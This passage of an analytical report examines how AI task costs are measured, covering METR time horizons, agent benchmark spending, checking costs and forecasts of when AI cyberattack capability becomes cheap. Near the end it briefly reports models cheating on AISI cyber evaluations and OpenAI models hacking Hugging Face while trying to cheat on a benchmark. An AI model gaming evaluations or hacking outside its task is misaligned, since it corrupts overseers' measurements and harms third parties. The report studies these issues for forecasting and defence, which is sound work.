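In addition to the index of price per token, Zhu built an index of price per task by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it uses on a benchmark task. The price per task isn't quite a cost per success, because the formula doesn't divide by the success rate. A higher success rate counts only through the model's capability score.

The November version finds no clear trend in either direction. All the intervals for the per-task series include zero. The data on token use start later than the price data, so the September series had only 17 months to work with, and a 13-month window used up most of them. The two window lengths gave opposite answers:

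| Window | Period | Log change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | September 2025 to August 2026 | +0.49 |
| 13 months | March to August 2026 | −0.92 |

For the 7-month window, Zhu also re-estimated the rate by repeatedly resampling the models. The interval ran from −0.45 to +1.39, or from a fall of 36% a year to a fourfold rise. Both series ended in the faulty month of August.

In September, Zhu concluded from these data that the price per token and the price per task were changing at different rates. The estimated gap between their annual rates was 0.98, with an interval from 0.02 to 1.95, which barely excludes zero. In the November abstract, Zhu claims only that the data don't establish a quality-adjusted decline in the price per task. Prices per task may still have fallen as fast as prices per token, or they may have risen.

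More months of data would help, but they wouldn't fix the way the series handles token use. Zhu has only one measurement of token use for each model, usually from late in its life, and applies it to every month the model was on sale. When OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026, a task would have become cheaper for anyone paying by the token, but the index would not have reflected the drop.

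## What a finished agent task costs

An AI agent works through a long task in many steps, running programs, reading the results and trying again. It can use tens of millions of tokens, and an early mistake can spoil every later step. Token use and reliability therefore affect the cost of an agent task far more than the cost of answering one exam question. Zhu's price-per-task series counted reliability only indirectly.

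### Measuring tasks by human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50% time horizon is the human working time of tasks that it would complete half the time. METR runs each model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

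probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is also measured in human time, and the agent's own working time is usually several times shorter.

| Model | Date of estimate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
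| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | At least 16 hours (8.5–55) |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The brackets show 95% intervals. The two Opus figures come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the Mythos figure comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The intervals are wide because only 5 of the 228 tasks took humans 16 hours or more. METR (2026) also timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of at least eight hours, and estimated the times for the rest.

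Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR added much longer tasks in its November update. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

That growth rate is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons themselves are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and any cost per human hour would change with it. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*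 (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's original tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that the 80%-success horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A cost per human hour measured on METR's tasks may therefore be much too low for ordinary office work.

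### Ord's argument that costs rise with horizons

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked how much agents with longer horizons cost to run in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% horizon divided by the length of that horizon. If horizons and costs both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same and agents remain as competitive with human workers as before. If costs grow faster than horizons, the best agents become less practical even as they complete longer tasks.

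METR couldn't simply hand over its bills. It lets a model keep working until more spending stops helping, and it sometimes spends many times more than that requires. Ord instead used a METR chart that plots each model's horizon against the budget for a task, and marked two points on each curve:

- At the sweet spot, the budget divided by the horizon is at its lowest. A 1% larger budget buys a 1% longer horizon here.
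- At the saturation point, it takes a 10% larger budget to buy a 1% longer horizon. Ord accepts that the choice of 10% is somewhat arbitrary.

On the chart, human engineers cost $120 an hour. At their most cost-effective task lengths, agents ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. They cost far more near their limits. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve flattened, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. That is about $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one, a 24-fold increase for a task 2.7 times as long.

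Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that practical uses of agents will fall further and further behind METR's trend.

The sample was small, and Ord didn't plot costs against release dates. The cost estimates for the two most expensive models were also doubtful. METR's page suggested that it had based them on o1's costs, but o1 cost $60 per million output tokens and GPT-5 cost $10. If METR used o1's list price, correcting it lowers GPT-5's cost on two-hour tasks from $120 an hour to about $20. Ord noticed the problem and warned against relying on the comparison with human wages.

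### Cost as a share of wages

An agent can cost more on a bigger task and still be as competitive with human labor. A later analysis of METR's data on individual runs compared the token cost of each successful run with the cost of paying a human to do the same task. For tasks close to a model's 50% horizon, recent leading models cost roughly 3% as much as the human, and this share hadn't risen from one model to the next.

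The same analysis recalculated the horizons under a spending limit, counting a success only if it cost less than a set fraction of the human price. Horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months with a limit of 1/4 of the human price, with a limit of 1/32, and with no limit.

The results differ from Ord's mainly because the "budget" in METR's chart is the most that an agent may spend on any one task. Raising it lets the agent finish a few tasks much longer than its horizon, and those successes lift the whole fitted curve. Ord's method then divides a budget large enough for a four-hour task by a horizon of less than two hours. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but reaching a horizon in that range under Ord's method takes a budget of more than $10. The 3% figure is the better guide to the price of a typical success.

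The 3% figure leaves out failures, though. At a 50% success rate there is one failure for every success, so if both cost the same, including failures doubles the share to 6%. In practice, including them made little difference for most models but raised the cost noticeably for o1 and o3. The human price may also be too high, because METR's testers had never seen the projects before. If someone who knows the project works three times as fast, 3% becomes 9%.

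At these levels, token prices hardly affect the average cost of a finished task. Suppose an agent's attempt costs 3% of the human price, and a human does the whole job whenever the agent fails. At a 50% success rate, the average cost is 3% + 50% = 53% of the human price. Free tokens would reduce that by 3 percentage points, while raising the success rate to 80% would reduce it by 30.

### What happens to the cost afterwards

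Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026 that every model in the analysis was among the best available at release, so the analysis couldn't show how quickly the same work gets cheaper. In Epoch's example, from FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

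Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability generally falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that only a $50,000 run can do today would cost $500 in two years. The decline might slow, because there is probably a size below which a model can't work well as an agent however it is trained.

Ord also expects costs to fall after a model's release, so the disagreement is about how long people have to wait. If the $350 an hour for o3 is accurate, the cost would reach the human wage of $120 in eight months if it fell fivefold a year, and in under six months if it fell tenfold. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, an eight-month delay would make the affordable horizon about a fifth as long as the record one, but both would grow at the same rate. Practical uses would fall further behind, as Ord predicts, only if the hourly cost of each new record kept rising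 relative to wages.

METR already has most of the data needed to test this. For each model, it would add up the spending on all runs near the 50% horizon, including failures, then divide by the number of successes and by the human price. Ord's argument implies that this ratio rises with release date, and the wage analysis implies that it stays flat. Most of METR's public records give only a total token count for each run, so they would need separate counts for input, cached input and output, along with the prices METR paid. The agent software should also be the same for every model. Testing Epoch AI's claim would instead require running cheap new models on the same old tasks every few months.

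### Failures that nobody notices

Cost per success is the right measure when failures are obvious and harmless. A program that must pass automatic tests nearly meets these conditions, but for many tasks somebody has to read the work to find the failures.

Suppose an attempt costs C and checking it costs K. The check catches a share d of the failures, and each failure that slips through costs L. The buyer keeps trying until an attempt passes the check:

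cost per accepted result = (C + K + (1 − R)(1 − d) × L) ÷ (R + (1 − R)(1 − d))

The numerator is the average cost of one attempt, and the denominator is the probability that the buyer accepts the attempt. When checking is free and perfect, the formula reduces to C ÷ R.

For example, a job might cost $480 if an engineer does it. An agent's attempt at the same job might cost $10, a 15-minute check $30, and fixing an unnoticed failure $2,000.

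| Success rate | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cost per success, C ÷ R | $20 | $12.50 | $10.10 |
| With a check that catches every failure | $80 | $50 | $40 |
| With a check that catches 90% of failures | $255 | $98 | $42 |
| With no check | $1,010 | $410 | $30 |

When the agent succeeds 50% of the time, using it unchecked costs twice as much as hiring the engineer. At a 99% success rate, checking its work costs more than it saves. The break-even success rate for checking is about 98.3%.

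An index based on the simple measure would show a 49% fall in cost as reliability rose from 50% to 99%. For a buyer whose checks catch 90% of failures, and who stops checking once the checks cost more than they save, the cost falls by 88%, from $255 to $30. Most of the gain from a reliable agent comes from saving people's time and avoiding damage, which don't appear on the AI provider's bill.

The 99% column is the hardest to measure. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

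Retrying also works less well than the formula suggests. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is 50%. Three tries would then produce at least one success 62.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

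An imperfect check makes this worse. If the agent can never do a task, a buyer who keeps retrying will eventually accept a wrong answer. Suppose the check in the example catches 90% of failures. About 9% of accepted results are then wrong if attempts are independent, and about 36% are wrong under METR's pattern with no limit on retries. Buyers therefore need a rule for when to stop retrying, and anyone building an index needs to assume one.

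### How fast the cost of a correct answer fell

Erol and colleagues tracked the lowest cost of a correct answer between May 2024 and February 2025, counting a human expert as one of the options. On competition mathematics, the cost halved every 2.6 months for MATH-500 and every 7.1 months for AIME 2024. Those rates are equivalent to about 25-fold and 3-fold a year, but they apply only to part of the cost. The fitted curve has a floor that doesn't decline:

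cost = a × e^(−bt) + c

The halving time applies only to the first term, so the total cost falls more slowly. The cost of answering basic arithmetic and knowledge questions typically dropped sharply with the first few releases and then levelled off.

Erol and colleagues also removed one type of model at a time from their analysis. Without reasoning models, the lowest cost on AIME would have been about five times as high. Without small, cheap models, the lowest cost would have been almost the same on AIME but about 15 times as high on two-digit addition. A single cost trend for "AI" would hide that different types of model drove progress on different tasks.

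They found no benefit on any of six benchmarks from majority voting, which runs a model several times and takes the most common answer. This is unsurprising, since three runs cost three times as much and so lower the cost per success only if they more than triple the success rate. But voting can save money when failures go unnoticed. In the example above, three independent runs at 80% give a correct majority 89.6% of the time. The simple cost per success rises from $12.50 to $33, but the full cost without checking falls from $410 to $238.

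### From $19 to $838 per solved task

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) has the best cost data on long agent tasks. It gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 tasks, such as repairing a faulty climate analysis or rebuilding a program from examples of its output. A task counts as solved if the model scores at least 0.95 out of 1.

| Model | Tasks solved | Cost of all 77 tasks | Cost per solved task |
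|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan hy4 | 15 | $285 | $19 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | $2,470 | $145 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | $5,200 | $163 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 37 | $30,581 | $838 |

The two middle rows are calculated from average costs per task. The $838 figure seems to be based on a slightly different count of solved tasks. Several of the researchers work at Tencent, which makes hy4.

GPT-6 Astra solved five more tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol for an extra $25,400, or about $5,100 per additional task. That could be worth paying, but only for tasks that no cheaper model can do. A buyer who tries hy4 first and switches to a more expensive model only when it fails would pay much less than $838 for most tasks, if failures are easy to recognise.

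For each model, between 83% and 99% of spending went on tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $101 on a solved task and $664 on an unsolved one. If the same ratio applied in the wage analysis, with one failure for each success, the estimated cost would rise from 3% to 23% of the human cost.

Failures cost so much because an agent resends its history at every step, and that history keeps growing. Across all the models, the third hour accounted for 51% of the spending but only 21% of the solutions, which cost $708 each, compared with $90 each in the first hour. GPT-6 Astra found 34 of its solutions in the first hour. If its spending followed the average pattern, stopping it then would have cut its cost per solved task from $838 to about $160. The same limit would have lost most of the solutions from hy4, a slower model whose median solution took two hours.

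The dollar figures are also higher than a buyer who uses caching would pay, because they include no discount for cached input. GPT-6 Astra used an average of 39.4 million tokens and $397 per task. That is about $10 per million tokens, its full price for new input, so nearly all the tokens must have been input. If 90% of that input were read from the cache at $1 per million tokens and the rest were written to the cache at $12.50 per million, each task would cost about $89, and each solved task less than $200.

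On the other hand, the benchmark provides free and accurate checking. When an agent announces that it has finished, the software tests the work and sends the agent back if the work fails. 92% of these announcements came in runs that never passed. GPT-6 Astra made an average of 24 in each unsolved run. At $30 a check, having a person do the checking would have cost an average of $720 per unsolved run, more than the tokens did.

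### A score depends on its budget

The UK AI Security Institute has measured how much scores depend on the number of tokens a model may use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with much larger token budgets than usual.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, points |
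|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Still, a FrontierMath score at a million tokens clearly understates what some models can do, while a SWE-Bench Pro score at the usual limit captures nearly all of what models can do on that test. Scores on cyberattack tests also kept rising with larger budgets.

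Larger budgets aren't necessarily good value. On FrontierMath, a larger budget raised the average score from about 51% to 63%. If every run had used its whole budget, the cost per success would have risen about eightfold. The actual increase was smaller because most runs ended early, when the model either reached a correct answer or began repeating itself.

Success also depends on other testing rules, such as whether a model can resubmit. Allowing resubmission raised success by 6 to 17 points. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, so part of that gain depends on someone knowing which one was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it wasn't.

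McFadyen and colleagues also split the progress between model generations into three parts. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this comparison and solved them more consistently on five, but used fewer tokens on only four. Newer models do best relative to older ones when budgets are larger, so an index with a small fixed budget would miss much of the improvement. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets, and a cost index could do the same with a curve of cost against success rate for each model.

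### What a monthly index would record

A monthly index of agent costs would need a fixed set of tasks with measured human times, some of them private so that developers can't train on them. New tasks should overlap with old ones for at least a month. For every run, the index keeper would add these items to the model details and token prices in the earlier log for GPT-5:

- the agent software, and the limits on tokens, time and attempts
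- the number of new input, cached input and output tokens, and any charges for tools
- the cost and success rate at several points during the run, so that the keeper can work out the best time to stop
- whether the agent claimed success, and whether an independent test agreed
- the minutes a person would need to check the result, and how many failures such a check would miss

Each task needs several runs, because an average success rate of 50% can mean that the agent completes every task half the time or that it always completes half the tasks and never completes the rest. The index's keeper would then publish the lowest cost of an accepted result at several success rates, using a few different estimates of what checking and unnoticed failures cost. A second series could divide the cost at each new model's horizon by human wages, to show whether the best agents are becoming less competitive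 with human workers.

This would be expensive. Running each model once on each task in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 cost about $56,000 at list prices, and METR's standard of six runs would bring that to about $335,000 a month. Caching, limiting the fast models to one hour and leaving out models that are clearly poor value would cut the bill considerably. The keeper would still need to run some expensive models to the end, because they are the only ones that solve a few of the tasks.

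## Forecasting when cyberattack capability becomes cheap

Computer security is a good test of whether a cost index can give useful warning, because some evaluators in that field publish what their agents spend. Suppose an agent can carry out an attack for $10,000. Defenders would want to know how long they have before the same attack costs $100. At the rates of decline in the earlier sections, that drop would take anywhere from under 18 months to several decades.

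### What simulated attacks cost

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models on two kinds of simulated attack. In each narrow task, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in one self-contained system. The two cyber ranges imitate small company networks, where the model has to work through a long series of steps.

In March 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular published results from tests with much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's runs still cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's cost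 less than $1 on easier tasks, up to $20 on most hard ones and nearly $100 on a few.

A run that used all 50 million tokens for less than $60 cost under $1.20 per million tokens. GPT-6 Astra's runs in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 came to about $10 per million with no discount for cached input, so caching probably explains much of the difference.

A bigger budget isn't always better value. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If success rises with the logarithm of the budget T, those two points give:

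success rate = 0.078 × ln(T ÷ 1.05 million)

Dividing T by this rate gives the number of tokens per success, assuming that every run uses its whole budget. The result is 40 million tokens at a budget of 2 million, 37 million at a budget of 2.9 million, and 167 million at a budget of 50 million. Tokens per success are lowest at the 2.9 million budget, where only 8% of runs succeed, while the largest budget comes closest to showing what the model can do. AISI and Irregular found a similar dip in their own data. They explain that beyond a certain point, extra tokens only prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

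This choice isn't available on the hardest tasks. The Last Ones, a cyber range, would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On the narrow tasks, raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14.

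AISI points out that large token budgets become affordable as tokens get cheaper. If the price of the same model's tokens fell 20-fold, the money that now buys a two-hour horizon would buy a 14-hour one. But sellers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Zhu's matched-model index fell 7% a year, and at that rate a 20-fold decline would take about 43 years. Long attacks are much more likely to become affordable through new models that cost less per token or need fewer tokens.

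The ranges also show how quickly an attack can go from impossible to possible. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed the second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that range before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The networks had no active defences, and the agents started with access to them.

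Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, calculated from AISI's first Mythos results that a human expert would do the job more cheaply and reliably. At $120 an hour, the rate in METR's chart, 20 hours of expert work costs $2,400. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time matches that cost per success if each attempt costs $1,440, and one that succeeds 30% of the time matches it at $720. With 100 million tokens per attempt, the most AISI used on its ranges, the break-even prices are $14.40 and $7.20 per million tokens. Whether the agent is cheaper than the expert therefore depends on the model's price and how much input comes from the cache, and it could easily change within a year.

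All these costs also need correcting for cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If evaluators count a run in which the model cheated as a success, the cost per success will be too low.

### A search that cost $3,476

The other detailed cost figures come from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money without anybody approving each transaction. Because these programs hold money, researchers can measure a successful attack in dollars. Xiao, Killian and colleagues did this, using only blockchain simulators, in a study that Anthropic published in December 2025.

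In the first test, ten models were tested on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, the models produced working attacks on 207 of them. This result is weak evidence about cost, because each contract was already known to have a flaw. In the second test, which was closer to a real search, two models examined 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws, and both found the same number of new flaws. The costs below are for GPT-5, the cheaper of the two.

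| | GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Average cost per contract examined | $1.22 |
| Cost of examining all 2,849 | $3,476 |
| Vulnerable contracts found | 2 |
| Cost per vulnerable contract found | $1,738 |
| Average simulated revenue per attack | $1,847 |
| Average profit | $109 |

The $1,738 cost per success includes spending on runs counted as failures. In nearly all of these, the agent found nothing, often because there was nothing to find. Xiao and colleagues consider the figure a rough upper bound, since better targeting would avoid many of these runs.

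This figure is also very uncertain. With only two finds, the 95% interval for the expected number of finds from such a search is about 0.24 to 7.2. The cost per find could therefore be anywhere from about $480 to $14,000, and the search may or may not be profitable on average.

The study gives three inconsistent figures for the fall in the median number of tokens per successful attack. One is 70.2% over four generations of Claude models, in about six months. Another is 65.8% over the same period, and the third is 22% every two months. At these rates, the number of tokens would fall by a factor of 11, 8.5 or 4.4 per year, respectively. These figures exclude any change in the price per token, which would also affect the cost of an attack.

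Revenue grew far faster than costs fell. On contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended, simulated revenue rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million in a year. Two flaws made up 92% of the total value, so the growth rate could be very different with another set of contracts. Still, a cost index alone can't track the profit from an attack, because profit also depends on how much money the target holds and how much of it the agent can take.

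### From $10,000 to $100

If costs fall at a constant log rate r, the time until a capability that costs C fits a budget of B is:

years = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ r

If the cost falls 13-fold a year, the time it takes to fall from $10,000 to $100 is ln(100) ÷ ln(13) = 4.61 ÷ 2.56 = 1.8 years.

Epoch AI found that the decline starts fast and slows with age, which calls for a different calculation. If the log rate slides steadily from 1.08 a quarter to 0.39 over two years, the total log fall after q quarters is:

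1.08q − 0.043q²

This reaches 4.61 after about 5.5 quarters, or 1.4 years.

| Assumed decline | Years from $10,000 to $100 |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, starting fast and slowing | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI, average of 13-fold a year | 1.8 |
| Fivefold a year, the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI, for a score first reached two years ago | 3.0 |
| Zhu's hedonic index, a log rate of 0.51 | 9.0 |
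| Zhu's matched-model index, a log rate of 0.07 | 66 |

The forecast depends mostly on the choice of index. Errors in the starting cost matter much less, because the formula uses its logarithm. If the attack costs $20,000, twice the assumed figure, the wait grows by 0.69 ÷ r years, which is about three months at 13-fold a year and 16 months at a log rate of 0.51. Halving the rate doubles the whole wait. The 95% interval around Zhu's hedonic rate alone gives waits from 5 to 42 years.

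Zhu's rates also describe the price of tokens at constant capability, whereas the formula requires the cost of a successful attack. Zhu's per-task series would be closer to that cost, but it shows no clear trend.

The smart contract study's figure of $1,738 per find, from October 2025, can be used to check the fast rates against the slow ones. It would fall to $100 by about mid-November 2026 at 13-fold a year, but not until 2031 at a log rate of 0.51. Repeating the search on a new batch of contracts would show which rate is closer, although the batch would have to be much larger to produce more than a handful of finds.

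### The average price and the cheapest success

An attacker needs only one model that works, so the cost frontier is a better guide to misuse than a market average. Suppose ten models can carry out an attack, each at $10,000 per success, and a new version of one of them cuts its cost to $100. The geometric mean of the ten costs falls by 37%, to about $6,300, while the lowest cost falls by 99%. Zhu's index would behave like the mean, which is reasonable for a statistician measuring what customers pay. But someone planning a theft has fewer reasons than a company to stay with a more expensive model.

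An attacker may be unable to use the cheapest model on sale, because providers refuse some requests and close accounts. The relevant frontier is the lowest cost among the models available to that attacker, which may be higher than the published frontier.

Attackers can also accept a lower success rate than most customers. A business might want an agent to be right 99% of the time, but a criminal with thousands of possible targets can profit from one that usually fails. How much failures matter depends on whether they alert anyone. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability R, and each failure has a probability d of leading the defenders to close the opening for good. The chance of ever getting in is:

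R ÷ (R + (1 − R) × d)

With R at 30% and d at 50%, the chance of eventual success is 46%, and spending more on further attempts will not raise it. This seriously limits an attacker who wants to break into one particular company, but it hardly matters to an attacker who can move on to another target, because that attacker's cost per success is still the cost of an attempt divided by R. A cost index is therefore more useful for forecasting opportunistic crime than for forecasting attacks on a specific, well-defended organisation.

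A warning index should count a model only after it succeeds in several out of ten attempts, because one lucky success by a cheap model can permanently lower the cost frontier.

### Skills that general benchmarks don't test

The fastest rates in the table come from the benchmarks that Roodman and Bye summarise, which cover mathematics, science and games of skill. Applying these rates to cyberattacks assumes that attack skill gets cheaper at the same pace. The token counts in the smart contract study give this assumption some support, because they fall 4- to 11-fold a year, which is similar to Gundlach and colleagues' estimates. But these counts cover only half a year, one developer's models and one kind of program.

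Progress in attack skills can also be uneven. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho (2026) compiled the public evidence on Mythos Preview, which was about seven months ahead of the trend at developing attacks from known weaknesses, though its real-world gain in finding new ones was less clear. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. A single capability score would hide these differences, so a forecast of attack costs needs a separate set of cyber tasks.

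### Thresholds and broken trends

As prices fall smoothly, an attack can cross an important threshold, such as becoming profitable, without any visible change in the index. GPT-5's search for vulnerable contracts made a profit of about 6% on its costs. If costs fall 13-fold a year, they fall by that much in nine days, so the same search could go from losing money to making it within days.

This effect is stronger for long attacks. The Last Ones range has 32 steps. If an agent completes each step independently with the same probability, it finishes the range 3% of the time when each step is 90% reliable, and 60% of the time when each step is 98.4% reliable. At the same cost per attempt, the cost per completed attack falls 17-fold. A benchmark of single steps would show the same improvement as a rise of only about 8 points, on a test that was already nearly too easy.

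AISI's estimates of past progress show how quickly a trend can change. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. The new estimate looked robust because it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

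AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Xiao and colleagues were already using in October 2025, at 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there takes 4.9 doublings, or 39 months at the first rate and 23 months at the second. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, over a year sooner than even the faster rate predicts. Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend when it came out, and six tasks are a small sample, but these probably don't explain so large a gap.

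The measured trend also depends on the token budget. For models from the past year, AISI's trend line was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A doubling time of four months at the smaller budget would therefore be two and a half months at the larger one.

### Labour and access

The formula assumes that tokens are the whole cost. If an attack also needs F dollars of other spending that doesn't fall, such as skilled labour, the wait becomes:

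years = ln(C ÷ (B − F)) ÷ r

Here C is the token cost alone. Suppose an attack needs $10,000 of tokens, the attacker's budget is $100, and the token cost falls 13-fold a year. The attack fits the budget after 1.8 years if it needs no labour, 2.1 years if it also needs $50 of labour, and 2.7 years if it needs $90. If it needs $100 of labour, which an engineer on $120 an hour earns in 50 minutes, it never fits the budget.

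How far AI reduces the need for such people therefore matters as much as its price. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial of this, which AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted security challenges designed to measure how much AI access helps people below expert level. Such a trial measures a cost that token prices leave out, and repeating it with each new generation of models would show whether F is falling too.

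Getting into a network also adds to the cost of an attack, but AISI's ranges begin after the attacker has access, so the cost of completing one excludes that stage. The ranges also lack active defences, which makes them cheaper to complete than a real attack on a company that monitors its systems. AISI plans to add defences to future tests, which will make the costs more realistic but harder to compare with the old ones.

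### Have cyber incidents risen?

If falling costs were already making attacks more common, surveys might show more victims. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, reports no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. At Epoch AI's average rate of decline, the cost of a fixed capability would have fallen by almost half between the two polls.

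This is useful evidence against a sudden wave of attacks on households, but a poll can miss a sizable increase. If each poll had asked 1,000 people and 10% had reported an incident in the first, the share would have had to rise to about 14% for the second to have a good chance of detecting the change. Polls of individuals also provide little evidence about attacks on companies.

Disclosures of software flaws rose sharply. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 major software and hardware organisations reported each month. The total was about 1,550 in June 2026 and 2,500 in July, compared with a record of about 490 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Flaws are often disclosed so that the maker can fix them, so the increase may be good for defenders. Epoch AI warns that part of the increase may come from greater interest in finding bugs. Spending more on the search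 would raise the count even if each find cost the same as before.

Claims that attacks have risen are weaker. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cyber incidents nearly tripled in six months as AI tools spread* (2026) relays an estimate from a post on X that annualised incidents rose from 3,500 to almost 10,000. It doesn't explain what counted as an incident, so it deserves little weight. At the end of November, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) listed recent cases in *Cybersecurity Monday*, including a loss of $6.34 billion in assets at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, breaches at 1Password and other technology companies, and a global outage of Microsoft 365. These cases came to light after Epoch AI's September poll. The list mixes breaches with outages and other problems, and it can't establish a trend without a comparable list for earlier months.

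So far, costs have fallen much faster than any reliable count of attacks has risen. This may be because attackers are slow to adopt new tools, defenders are benefiting as much as attackers, or tokens were never the main expense.

### Warning from costs and warning from peak capability

Most safety testing measures what the best model can do with a generous budget. This is the only way to catch a capability when it first appears. The Cooling Tower range had no price until a new version of Mythos Preview completed it, so an index would have given no warning. A capable model can also cause harm before anyone sells it. In late July 2026, as Epoch AI recounts, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, which had no list price to track, had hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security benchmark.

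Testing for peak capability isn't especially expensive. At AISI's average of $10 a run, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $10,000. The bigger danger is that evaluators stop too early and report that a model failed a task it would have completed with a larger budget.

But a test of peak capability doesn't show how many people can afford it, and most misuse seems to involve less capable models. Anthropic (2026) described malicious operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and, with one exception, none of its stronger Fable or Mythos-class models. This may partly reflect availability, and Anthropic can only describe the cases it caught. Still, the pattern fits the concern in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) that cheaper and more efficient models deserve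 more attention than they get.

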